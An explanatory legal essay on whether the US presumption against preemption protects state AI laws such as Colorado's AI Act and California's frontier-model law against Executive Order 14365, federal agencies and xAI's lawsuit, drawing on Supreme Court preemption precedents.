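# The Presumption Against Preemption as a Defense of US State AI Laws

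## How federal law displaces state law, and what the presumption adds

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the presumption against preemption, US courts reading a federal statute assume that Congress left the states' ordinary regulatory powers in place unless it clearly meant to displace them. The rule matters to artificial intelligence because the states have passed AI laws, Congress has passed no general one, and the White House wants many of the state laws set aside. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to challenge or discourage state AI laws, and his administration has since urged Congress to preempt those that depart from its own policy. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that state legislators, including Republicans, had still introduced more AI bills by June than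 in the year before. Defenders of the state laws use the presumption to oppose the order, the agencies and, with less force, the bills in Congress.

Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature passed in 2024, required companies that built or used AI systems for decisions such as hiring, lending or housing to take reasonable care that the systems did not discriminate unlawfully. The law has drawn a lawsuit, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189.

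California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to publish protocols for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. ABC News gives a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack as examples of such catastrophes.

### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it and the country's treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". State judges must follow them whatever their own state's law provides, so federal law prevails when the two conflict. The hard question is usually whether a federal statute on a subject such as drug labels or grain conflicts with state law at all, and how far the conflict extends.

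The states stand to lose their police power, which is their general authority to legislate for health, safety, welfare and fair dealing. Congress has no such general authority and must base each statute on a power listed in the Constitution. For business regulation, that is usually the power over interstate commerce, which is so broad that federal and state rules often apply to the same company.

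*Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer by Pepper and Sykes, sorts preemption cases by whether Congress wrote explicit preemptive language or left courts to find its intent in a statute's structure and purpose. In the first kind, called express preemption, a clause in the federal statute identifies the state laws it bars. For example, Congress barred states from enforcing any law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services, so a state cannot cap the price of a ticket from Denver to Chicago.

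Courts infer field preemption, even without an express preemption clause, where federal regulation leaves no room for state rules on a subject, even harmless ones. For example, a state may refuse a new nuclear power plant on economic grounds, but it may not write its own radiation-safety code for the plants it has.

Courts also infer preemption from two kinds of conflict between state and federal law. Impossibility preemption applies when a party cannot obey both laws. For example, federal law requires the maker of a generic drug to copy the brand-name label, so a state cannot hold that maker liable for failing to add a warning. Obstacle preemption applies when a party could obey both laws but the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver argued that state law required Honda to install airbags. Honda could have done so without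 breaking any federal rule, but the federal Department of Transportation had wanted carmakers to phase in a mix of airbags and other restraints, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have undermined that mix.

For every kind of inferred preemption, a court has to work out what Congress wanted, and even an express clause leaves room to argue about how much it covers. Courts apply the presumption when they interpret federal law in either situation.

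### A grain dealer's complaint

The standard wording of the presumption comes from the Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947). The Rice partnership dealt in grain and stored it in Illinois warehouses. In 1944 it complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that the warehousemen charged too much, gave the federal government better rates than other customers, mixed the public's good grain with inferior grain of their own, kept unsafe elevators and had no state license. The warehousemen held federal licenses under the United States Warehouse Act, and they asked a federal court to stop the state proceedings, arguing that the Act had ended Illinois's authority over the subject.

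Justice William Douglas wrote for the Court that Congress had legislated in a field the states had traditionally occupied. The Court therefore began "with the assumption that the historic police powers of the States" survive a federal statute unless displacing them "was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress."

Illinois then lost most of the case. The Court considered twelve matters in the complaint and ruled that the state could not act on nine of them, including rates, discrimination between customers, the safety of the elevators and the state license itself. Illinois kept its power to approve the warehousemen's contracts with their affiliates, their contracts with other utilities, and their issues of longer-term securities, because Congress had adopted no policy on those three matters.

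The history of the Act overcame the assumption. In 1916 Congress had made the federal scheme subordinate to state warehouse law. In 1931 it struck that language out, stopped requiring licensees to post a bond for their duties under state law, and made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over them "exclusive". A Senate committee explained that a federal licensee could operate "without regard to State acts." The Supreme Court conceded that a milder reading, on which state rules would fall only when they conflicted with federal ones, had "great plausibility" at first sight. But it held that if the federal Act regulated a matter in any way, the state could not, even where the federal rule was weaker. Illinois, for instance, lost its power to set storage rates even though the Secretary could not set them and could only suspend or revoke the license of a warehouseman who charged exorbitant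 ones.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined in dissent by Justice Wiley Rutledge, began from much the same assumption but reached the opposite conclusion. He read "exclusive" as covering only the powers that the Secretary could actually use, and he doubted that Congress had ended seventy years of state rate-setting without replacing it. The presumption puts the burden on whoever claims preemption, but judges who accept it can still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough.

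### Cigarettes and pacemakers

The Supreme Court applied the presumption to a whole regulatory scheme in *Rice*, and to the wording of an express preemption clause in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. She and her husband had sued three cigarette makers under New Jersey law, in part for failing to warn her, and their son continued the case. The companies relied on the federal cigarette-labeling statute. Its 1965 version barred anyone from requiring a "statement relating to smoking and health" on packages beyond the federal warning, or any such statement in advertising for properly labeled cigarettes.

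Seven justices read this narrowly. The clause stopped legislatures and agencies from ordering particular warnings, they held, and left damages suits alone. The presumption was one reason among several. Another was that Congress, in a 1986 statute on smokeless tobacco, had barred state warning labels and preserved damages suits in the same breath, so the two could evidently live together. The justices also reasoned that where Congress has written a clause that reliably shows its intent, matters outside the clause stay with the states. (That inference has limits. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had an express clause that did not reach the driver's suit, and the Court found an implied conflict all the same.)

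But Congress had rewritten the cigarette clause in 1969 to bar any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" under state law with respect to advertising or promotion. The presumption had helped keep the reading of the 1965 clause narrow, but four justices, whose opinion controlled the outcome, thought the 1969 wording plainly broad enough to reach duties under judge-made common law. Some of the family's claims therefore failed for the later years, while others, including fraud, survived.

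Four years later, the Supreme Court decided *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker that failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued in Florida over its design, its manufacture and the lack of a warning. The federal statute on medical devices bars any state "requirement" that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and Medtronic argued that this ruled out every common-law claim. The Court disagreed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the suspect part onto the market because it was "substantially equivalent" to older devices. That kind of review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The agency had never required any particular design, so Lohr's design claim did not contradict a federal design requirement.

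*Rice* had tied the presumption to fields that the states traditionally occupied. The Supreme Court now applied it "in all pre-emption cases", and "particularly" in those fields. The Court also used it to decide how far a preemption clause reaches, although some dissenting justices had wanted to use it only to decide whether Congress meant to preempt anything at all. It described the states' traditional ground broadly, as the protection of "the lives, limbs, health, comfort, and quiet of all persons." Four justices went further and wrote that only much plainer language could persuade them that Congress had taken away every remedy for injured people, but that passage lacked a fifth vote and does not bind other courts.

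### Wyeth v. Levine

The presumption's greatest success in the Supreme Court was *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received injections of a painkiller and Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. They did not help, so she returned later that day. This time a physician assistant injected the Phenergan directly into a vein, a method called IV push, although it could have been given through a slow saline drip. Phenergan causes irreversible gangrene if it enters an artery, and some of it did. Doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm.

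Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth in Vermont. The drug's label warned of gangrene and amputation if the drug reached an artery, but it carried no specific warning about IV push. Evidence at trial showed that a drip almost eliminates the danger and that at least 20 earlier injections had ended in amputation. The jury found the label inadequate and awarded $7.4 million, which the court reduced to allow for the settlement. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label, in 1955 and again when the company changed it, and that a state jury should not be allowed to find fault with it.

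Wyeth argued that the presumption should not apply because the states could no longer claim drug labeling as their field after more than a century of federal regulation. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, answered that Wyeth had misunderstood the rule. The presumption takes account of "the historic presence of state law" and does not depend on the absence of federal regulation, so it can apply even to a subject the federal government has regulated for a century.

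Wyeth's impossibility argument failed because an FDA regulation lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning as soon as it files for the change, without waiting for approval. The FDA might later have rejected a stronger warning about IV push, but the Supreme Court required "clear evidence" that it would have, and Wyeth had none. The trial court had found that neither the FDA nor Wyeth gave the IV-push question more than passing attention.

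Wyeth's remaining argument was obstacle preemption. It contended that FDA approval set both a minimum standard for manufacturers and a maximum that no state could exceed. The statute's history weighed against this. When Congress enlarged the FDA's powers in 1962, it added a savings clause (a provision that keeps state law in force), under which state law would give way only to a "direct and positive conflict". In 1976 it enacted an express preemption clause for medical devices, the one in *Lohr*, but not for prescription drugs. It also never gave injured patients a federal remedy, presumably because they already had state ones.

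Wyeth did have a statement from the FDA. In December 2000 the agency proposed a rule on the content and format of drug labels and announced that the rule would not preempt state law. In 2006 it issued the final version with a preamble, the explanatory text that precedes a regulation. There the agency declared that its approval of a label was both floor and ceiling and preempted contrary state law, and it singled out failure-to-warn suits as a threat to its role.

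The Supreme Court gave the preamble no deference. Stevens wrote that a regulation with the force of law can preempt state law, but the preamble was only the FDA's opinion that state law stood in its way, and Congress had not authorized the agency to preempt state law directly. The weight of such an opinion depends on its "thoroughness, consistency, and persuasiveness." The FDA had given the states no notice of its new position and no chance to comment. It had also reversed its long-standing view without a reasoned explanation. As late as 1998, it had disclaimed any wish to stop states from adding labeling requirements. In *Geier*, by contrast, the Department of Transportation had conducted a formal rulemaking, and the justices had found the conflict themselves in the rule and its record before they considered the department's view.

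The decision is a strong precedent for the states, though support for its reasoning was narrower than the six votes for Levine suggest. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately to stress that the Court had not considered a specific regulation with the force of law. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result and found it unnecessary to decide whether the presumption applied. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the presumption should not apply in cases of implied conflict. He also raised a serious practical objection that juries see only the patient whom the drug maimed, while the FDA must also weigh the patients it helped.

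### Why presume anything

The justices' main reason for the rule is respect for the states. In *Lohr* they called the states "independent sovereigns in our federal system" and inferred that Congress "does not cavalierly pre-empt" claims under their law. The justices also expect Congress to say so plainly when it means to take away a power that the states have long used, as it did in 1931 when it made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority exclusive. If Congress knows that people are suing under state law and does nothing about it for decades, its silence counts in the states' favor. Stevens relied heavily on such silence in *Wyeth*, treating seventy years without a preemption clause for prescription drugs as "powerful evidence" of what Congress wanted.

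The presumption may be an optimistic description of how Congress drafts statutes. It also has an effect that does not depend on that description being accurate. When a statute is unclear, the party that wants state law displaced has to ask Congress for a clearer one. Businesses that operate in all fifty states tend to dislike that arrangement. One of their associations, the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, asked the Supreme Court in a 2026 brief to abandon the presumption as contrary to the Supremacy Clause. Pepper and Sykes, who take no side, cautiously describe it as a canon that the Court has applied "at times".

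## Which state AI laws the presumption covers, and how much weight courts give it

Courts apply the presumption most readily in fields that the states have traditionally occupied, and artificial intelligence is not one of them. Whether a state AI law qualifies therefore depends on how a judge describes the field. A statute on hiring software is both an employment and consumer protection law, which states have passed for generations, and a rule for a product sold nationwide, which seems more like a matter for Congress. Lawyers defending a state tend to define the field by the harm the law addresses, while their opponents define it by what the law regulates.

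The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce raised this weakness in its 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, asking at what level of generality a court should decide what counts as a traditional state concern. In 1985 the Court had rejected a similar test, based on "traditional" functions of government, as unworkable. The objection is fair, but courts in preemption cases have continued to decide which fields are traditional state concerns.

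### Tankers and the federal exception

*United States v. Locke* (2000) is the main authority for refusing to apply the presumption in areas with a long history of federal regulation. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Washington State wrote its own safety rules for oil tankers. An association of tanker owners sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted four of the rules, on crew training, English proficiency, the navigation watch and accident reporting. Justice Anthony Kennedy treated them as rules about maritime commerce, which Congress has regulated since 1789, though Washington could fairly call them measures to keep oil off its beaches, an ordinary use of a state's police power. He wrote that no presumption arises where there is "a history of significant federal presence".

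Nine years later, in *Wyeth*, the Court applied the presumption despite a century of federal drug regulation. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. One possible distinction is that patients had always sued over medicines under state law, while the rules for ships in interstate and foreign trade were largely federal from the start.

*Locke* is hard to use against state AI laws because Congress has no long record of regulating AI. A company would need to point to a history of federal regulation in telecommunications, export controls or national defense, and then persuade a judge that the state law belongs to that field. If the judge chooses a narrower field, such as frontier model development (building the most capable AI systems), neither the states nor Congress has a tradition of regulating it. The presumption should still apply there in some weaker form, since the Court in *Lohr* stated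 it for all preemption cases.

### Sports bets or swaps

Federal judges have disagreed since 2025 about the same labeling problem in cases involving Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events such as football games. State regulators consider this unlicensed sports betting, while Kalshi says the contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative. The federal Commodity Exchange Act gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on the exchanges it licenses. The Trump administration sides with Kalshi, and in October 2026 the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

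In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), the Third Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a preliminary order that stops New Jersey from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi's sports contracts. It was the first federal appeals court to find such preemption, according to *Where The Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (ElHachem, 2026). The majority looked at the regulation of federally licensed exchanges and did not ask whether the Commodity Exchange Act displaces all state gambling law, because Kalshi had not argued that it does. The majority feared a return to "exactly the patchwork" of state rules that Congress had replaced by creating the CFTC, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *A divided Third Circuit holds that the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction*.

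Judge Jane Roth dissented. She thought the contracts were gambling, whether or not they were also swaps, and applied the presumption. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Third Circuit affirms preliminary injunction in favor of Kalshi*, she considered the presumption especially strong for gambling and thought trading on licensed exchanges was only a "subfield", too small to support field preemption.

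Maryland did better in *KalshiEX LLC v. Martin*, where a District of Maryland judge refused Kalshi's 2025 request for a similar order. In its 2025 brief to the Fourth Circuit, Kalshi complained that the judge had assumed the contracts were swaps and ruled for the state anyway, "relying heavily on a presumption against preemption". Kalshi also invoked *Locke*, arguing that the federal government had concerned itself with derivatives trading for over a century.

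The Fourth Circuit ruled for Maryland on November 17, 2026, again by two votes to one (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). Judge Roger Gregory wrote that Congress "knows how to displace traditional state police powers when it chooses". But Judge Stephanie Thacker reached the same result on different grounds, so the presumption alone does not explain the ruling. Judge DeAndrea Benjamin dissented because she considered the contracts to be swaps. In August, the Ninth Circuit had upheld in part an order ending Kalshi's protection from Nevada's regulators (*KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*, 2026).

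The Supreme Court may have to resolve the dispute over Kalshi. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) covered New Jersey's petition in September. *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia backed the petition in October. By November 9, Vladeck counted three pending petitions and thought the Court might take up the dispute this term.

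These cases are mildly encouraging for defenders of state AI laws. Kalshi has a federally licensed exchange and a statute containing the words "exclusive jurisdiction," yet by Raymond's count three appeals courts have ruled against the company and one for it. An AI company fighting California has the administration's support but no such statute. Relying on the presumption is still risky for a state, because judges interpreting the same Act and the same kind of contract disagreed about which field was at issue.

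### Hiring software and frontier models

Colorado has the easier argument, because its 2024 act targeted discrimination. New York outlawed discrimination in private employment in 1945, and when Congress did the same in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it preserved state laws that did not conflict with the act. Heavy federal regulation of discrimination therefore does little to weaken Colorado's argument.

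But the Colorado act also placed duties on developers, who may be based in another state and sell the same system in all fifty. To that extent, Colorado was regulating a national software market. A judge could accept that description of the developers' duties and still treat the employers' duties as ordinary employment law. The same reasoning would apply to the replacement, SB 26-189, wherever it imposes the same kinds of duties.

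It is less clear whether the presumption covers California's frontier law. Defenders can call it a public safety law, since a power outage or a biological attack would harm Californians, and *Lohr* treated protecting lives and health as a traditional state role. But Washington's tanker rules were also safety rules, and that did not save them from preemption. Opponents can also argue that the law covers only developers of the largest models, who have customers everywhere, and that defending against biological weapons is a federal job.

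California's best answer is that the Coast Guard already had tanker rules when Washington State wrote its own, whereas Congress has set up no comparable scheme for frontier models. California's publication and reporting duties also intrude less on a national market than a rule about how to build the models would.

### The word "notwithstanding"

Some judges would give the presumption no weight in any field. They rely on an argument from *Preemption*, a 2000 article by Caleb Nelson, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The argument concerns the last words of the Supremacy Clause, which binds state judges to federal law, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding."

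Eighteenth-century courts were reluctant to find that a new statute had repealed an old one by implication, so when the two seemed to conflict, judges strained to read the new one in a way that let both stand. A legislature could prevent this by stating that the new statute applied notwithstanding any earlier law to the contrary. Judges then gave the new statute its natural meaning, even if that meant the old one was repealed. Nelson reads the Supremacy Clause as a single instruction of this kind that covers all federal statutes. On his view, a judge who uses the presumption to avoid a conflict with state law is straining the federal statute in the way the framers ruled out.

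Four justices adopted this argument in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), a case about generic-drug labels. Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote for the result but did not join that part of Justice Thomas's opinion, so the argument does not bind other courts. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, called the argument "a direct assault" on the presumption.

The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce claims five justices for the argument by adding Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined a similar opinion by Thomas in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). That count is misleading because it includes both Scalia, who died in 2016, and Gorsuch, who replaced him. The Chamber also attributes the use of the presumption in *Cipollone* to a plurality, although seven justices joined that part of the opinion, and it quotes a sentence from a partial dissent by Thomas without labeling it as one.

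It also quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett on a "significant tension with textualism", but she was writing in a student-loan case about a broader class of judge-made rules. In a 2010 article, before she became a judge, she suggested that *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) might be an early statement of the presumption. The Chamber rejects that reading, dating the rule to 1933 and treating it as a product of New Deal politics.

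Defenders of the presumption reply on federalism grounds that the phrase Nelson relies on settles only which law wins once a state law is "to the Contrary". A court must first decide what Congress enacted and whether the two laws conflict, and the presumption applies at that earlier step. Defenders add that the states have a voice in Congress, and that requiring clear language makes members of Congress decide openly whether to preempt state law. Congress has also been writing statutes with *Rice* on the books since 1947. Nelson's objection is strong against a judge who uses the presumption to pick the less natural of two readings, but much weaker against one who uses it only to break a tie.

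Nelson's approach would also hurt businesses in one way, because it would limit preemption to cases where state and federal law contradict each other. Thomas, for related reasons, entirely rejects obstacle preemption, the doctrine that a state law is preempted if it frustrates a federal purpose. Companies that cannot point to a federal rule that a state AI law contradicts will usually want to rely on that doctrine, so a court that fully adopted Thomas's view might hurt them more than it helped.

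### Puerto Rico's debts and the divided circuits

The presumption has weakened most where Congress has written an express preemption clause. *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) concerned a Puerto Rico law that let its public utilities restructure their debts over creditors' objections. The Supreme Court held that a clause in the federal Bankruptcy Code barring states from doing this also covered Puerto Rico. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that because the statute contained an express preemption clause, the Court would "not invoke any presumption against pre-emption" and would look to the clause's plain wording.

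The Court did not overrule *Cipollone* or *Lohr*, which had applied the presumption to express clauses. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain of the Ninth Circuit complained that *Franklin* "left much room for confusion". The justices might have abolished the presumption for express clauses, or they might not have needed it in an easy case.

By the Chamber's count, seven federal circuits no longer apply the presumption to express preemption clauses: the First, Fourth, Fifth, Eighth, Ninth, Tenth and Eleventh. The Ninth includes California and the Tenth includes Colorado. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, still applies it. So does the Third, which reasoned that *Franklin* was about bankruptcy and involved no historic police power. State courts often apply it too.

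Congress has not yet written an express clause for AI in general, so for now a challenge to a state AI law will mostly have to rest on implied preemption. There the presumption is healthier. The Chamber itself lists decisions since 2019 in which the Third, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits applied it to implied preemption. A federal judge in California could thus use the presumption to reject an implied conflict and then have to drop it the day Congress passes an express clause. (The Fifth Circuit declared in 2012 that it was "unable to assess" whether the presumption still existed in implied cases.)

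The Supreme Court's recent opinions on implied preemption don't mention the presumption, an omission the Chamber calls "the silent treatment". But the states won in both of the Chamber's main examples, so the cases help its argument less than they seem to. The Court let Kansas prosecute workers who had used other people's Social Security numbers, and it let Virginia keep a ban on uranium mining.

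### Roundup

The Supreme Court had an opportunity to settle the matter in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He sued its maker, Monsanto, in Missouri for leaving a cancer warning off the label, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. The federal pesticide statute has a clause headed "Uniformity", which bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Missouri Court of Appeals started from the presumption and found no difference, since both state and federal law require adequate warnings.

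In June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, 7–2. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide, it must find that the label contains every necessary warning. The manufacturer must then use that label until the agency approves or requires a change. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and it had never required a cancer warning. The approved label was therefore a federal requirement, and Missouri was adding to it. Kavanaugh wrote that treating both laws as a general duty to warn meant arguing "at far too high a level of generality".

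Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Gorsuch, thought the real federal requirement was the statute's ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include those without adequate warnings, and that Missouri required the same thing. She relied on a provision under which registration is no defense to an offense such as misbranding. In 1999, for example, the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, and it later penalized Monsanto for misbranding because the product could leak onto the user. Kavanaugh replied that the provision governs the EPA's own enforcement, not state lawsuits.

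No opinion in the case relied on the presumption. The only mention is Jackson's description of it as an alternative ground for *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court's earlier decision on the same clause. The majority did not correct the Missouri court for using the presumption or accept the Chamber's invitation to abolish it. Sotomayor voted for preemption although she had defended the presumption in *Mensing*, and Gorsuch voted against preemption although he had joined Thomas's criticism of the presumption.

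The earlier Roundup appeals also had outcomes that the courts' positions on the presumption would not have predicted. The Eleventh Circuit refused to apply the presumption but still ruled that federal law did not preempt the failure-to-warn claims. The Third Circuit, which still applies the presumption to express preemption clauses, did not rely on it and ruled for Monsanto. When a statute has an express preemption clause, judges' reading of its words seems to matter much more than their view of the presumption.

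Commentators disagree about how far *Durnell* reaches. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects other industries to invoke the decision wherever Congress has paired federal approval with a similar clause. The law professor Michael Herz, in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, thinks the decision rested on one provision of one statute and warns against drawing larger conclusions about preemption. Herz's reading better fits AI at present because Congress has created no general system for approving AI models before sale, so a state that demands a warning or a safety protocol is not contradicting an approved label.

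Thomas joined Kavanaugh's opinion in full but separately questioned whether federal agencies can preempt state law. The Supremacy Clause makes only the Constitution, treaties and federal laws supreme, so an agency's decision could qualify only as a federal law, which has to pass both houses of Congress and go to the President. If the decision counts as law anyway, Thomas wrote, it arguably violates the separation of powers, and if it does not, it seems unable to preempt anything. He conceded that a state should probably not force a company to act against a federal regulation that has the force of law. No other justice joined him, and both parties had assumed that agencies can preempt state law.

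## Whether an executive order, the FTC or the FCC can preempt state AI laws

A court can apply the presumption only after someone identifies the federal law that supposedly displaces the state law. Opponents of state AI laws have struggled to do this. They have three candidates, none of which is an act of Congress: Executive Order 14365; a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct; and a possible proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies.

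### A bombing at Bagram

In November 2016 a Taliban operative blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. He worked there for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had confronted him before he could reach a larger crowd, and the explosion fractured Hencely's skull and injured his brain. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law and lost in the Fourth Circuit, which held that federal law preempts all such claims against contractors under military command in wartime, even contractors who disobeyed the military.

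The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Thomas wrote for six justices that a federal rule can override state law only if it comes from the Constitution or from "a valid statute enacted by Congress." Fluor could cite only an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act that protects the government, not contractors. Thomas's reasoning did not depend on the presumption. This makes the decision more useful to the states in one respect, because even a judge who shares his dislike of the presumption can require a statute.

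Thomas acknowledged a narrow exception for "uniquely federal interests". In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Court had protected manufacturers of military equipment from state suits over their designs when they followed precise federal specifications. An AI company that built a feature to the Pentagon's specifications might have the same defense for that feature, but not for a chatbot it sells to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the three dissenters went further and argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government barred Hencely's suit even without a statute. An administration that treats AI as a matter of national security might want to extend that argument, but it comes from a dissent and concerned combat operations.

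Thomas took his sentence about valid statutes from *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the case about workers who had used other people's Social Security numbers. The workers argued that state prosecutions would upset federal officials' choices about which immigration cases to pursue. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, answered that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities of federal officers. The federal government had sided with Kansas, but the Court's reasoning would also apply if an administration objected to the state prosecutions.

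### What the order can do

President Trump's order told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarizes several other instructions. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force, and the FTC also had 90 days to explain when its own statute preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard after Commerce published its list. It also threatened some states' broadband grants.

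An executive order gives instructions to federal officials. The President can tell the Attorney General which suits to bring, but a state law remains enforceable until a court finds that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though Bush issued it to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Presidents have sometimes displaced state law through agreements that settle claims with foreign governments, but a domestic order about AI is not such an agreement.

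The order directs officials to act consistently with existing law and separately calls for legislation to preempt state AI laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, reasonably infer from this request that the order's drafters knew an order was not enough to preempt those laws.

The presumption against preemption does not apply to conditions on broadband grants. A state that repeals an AI law to keep its grant has agreed to a bargain, perhaps reluctantly, and federal law has not displaced the state's law. A state that objects would argue that Congress never authorized the condition, or did not state it clearly enough for states to know what they were accepting. The Supreme Court does require clear language for grant conditions, but that requirement is a limit on Congress's spending power, separate from the presumption.

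### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI act, which was due to take effect on June 30. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the six claims in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) rest on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, and none is a preemption claim.

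The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that this was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department relied only on equal protection, and *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes its two theories. The first was that the act forced companies to discriminate by making them answer for outcomes that fell more heavily on one group. The second was that the act permitted discrimination by exempting systems whose only purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The order had listed preemption among the task force's possible grounds, but the department most likely left it out because it had no good statute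 to cite.

After the department intervened, Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a motion for a preliminary injunction, which xAI would file after he finished writing rules. On May 14, Colorado replaced the act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. To continue its challenge, xAI would have to direct its claims at the new law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for business interests, counts the episode as the task force's first win. xAI did get what it wanted for the time being, but through an agreement rather than a ruling on the act. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force, and both Weiser and Colorado's governor had criticized the act before anyone sued.

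Even a very strong presumption would not have helped Weiser against those claims, because they rest on the Constitution and give a judge no federal statute to interpret. xAI claimed that Colorado was compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and was denying it equal protection. It also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Constitution stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce, or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has done nothing. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* explains that, under that doctrine, xAI objected to Colorado regulating work done entirely outside the state. Colorado's best answer to that objection is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms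 were in other states.

### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC has made the administration's most serious attempt to find a federal law that conflicts with a state AI law. On July 1, 2026, more than three months after the order's deadline, it proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. It approved the notice 2–0 and took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026).

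Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC thinks AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output they can produce. On this view, a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal has deceived its customers, and a state law requiring the steering is no defense. The FTC concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

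Taken literally, that conclusion is hard to dispute, since any state law gives way to the extent that it conflicts with valid federal law. The disagreement is over whether there is a conflict. In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) agrees that Section 5 covers AI products but disputes that companies implicitly promise the best output. Without that promise, a company that adjusts its model has not necessarily misled anyone.

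The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, but its case against that law is weaker than it was a few months earlier. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency argues that the revised law raises the same problem as the old one because a developer might still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate, and might change the system's output to avoid that risk.

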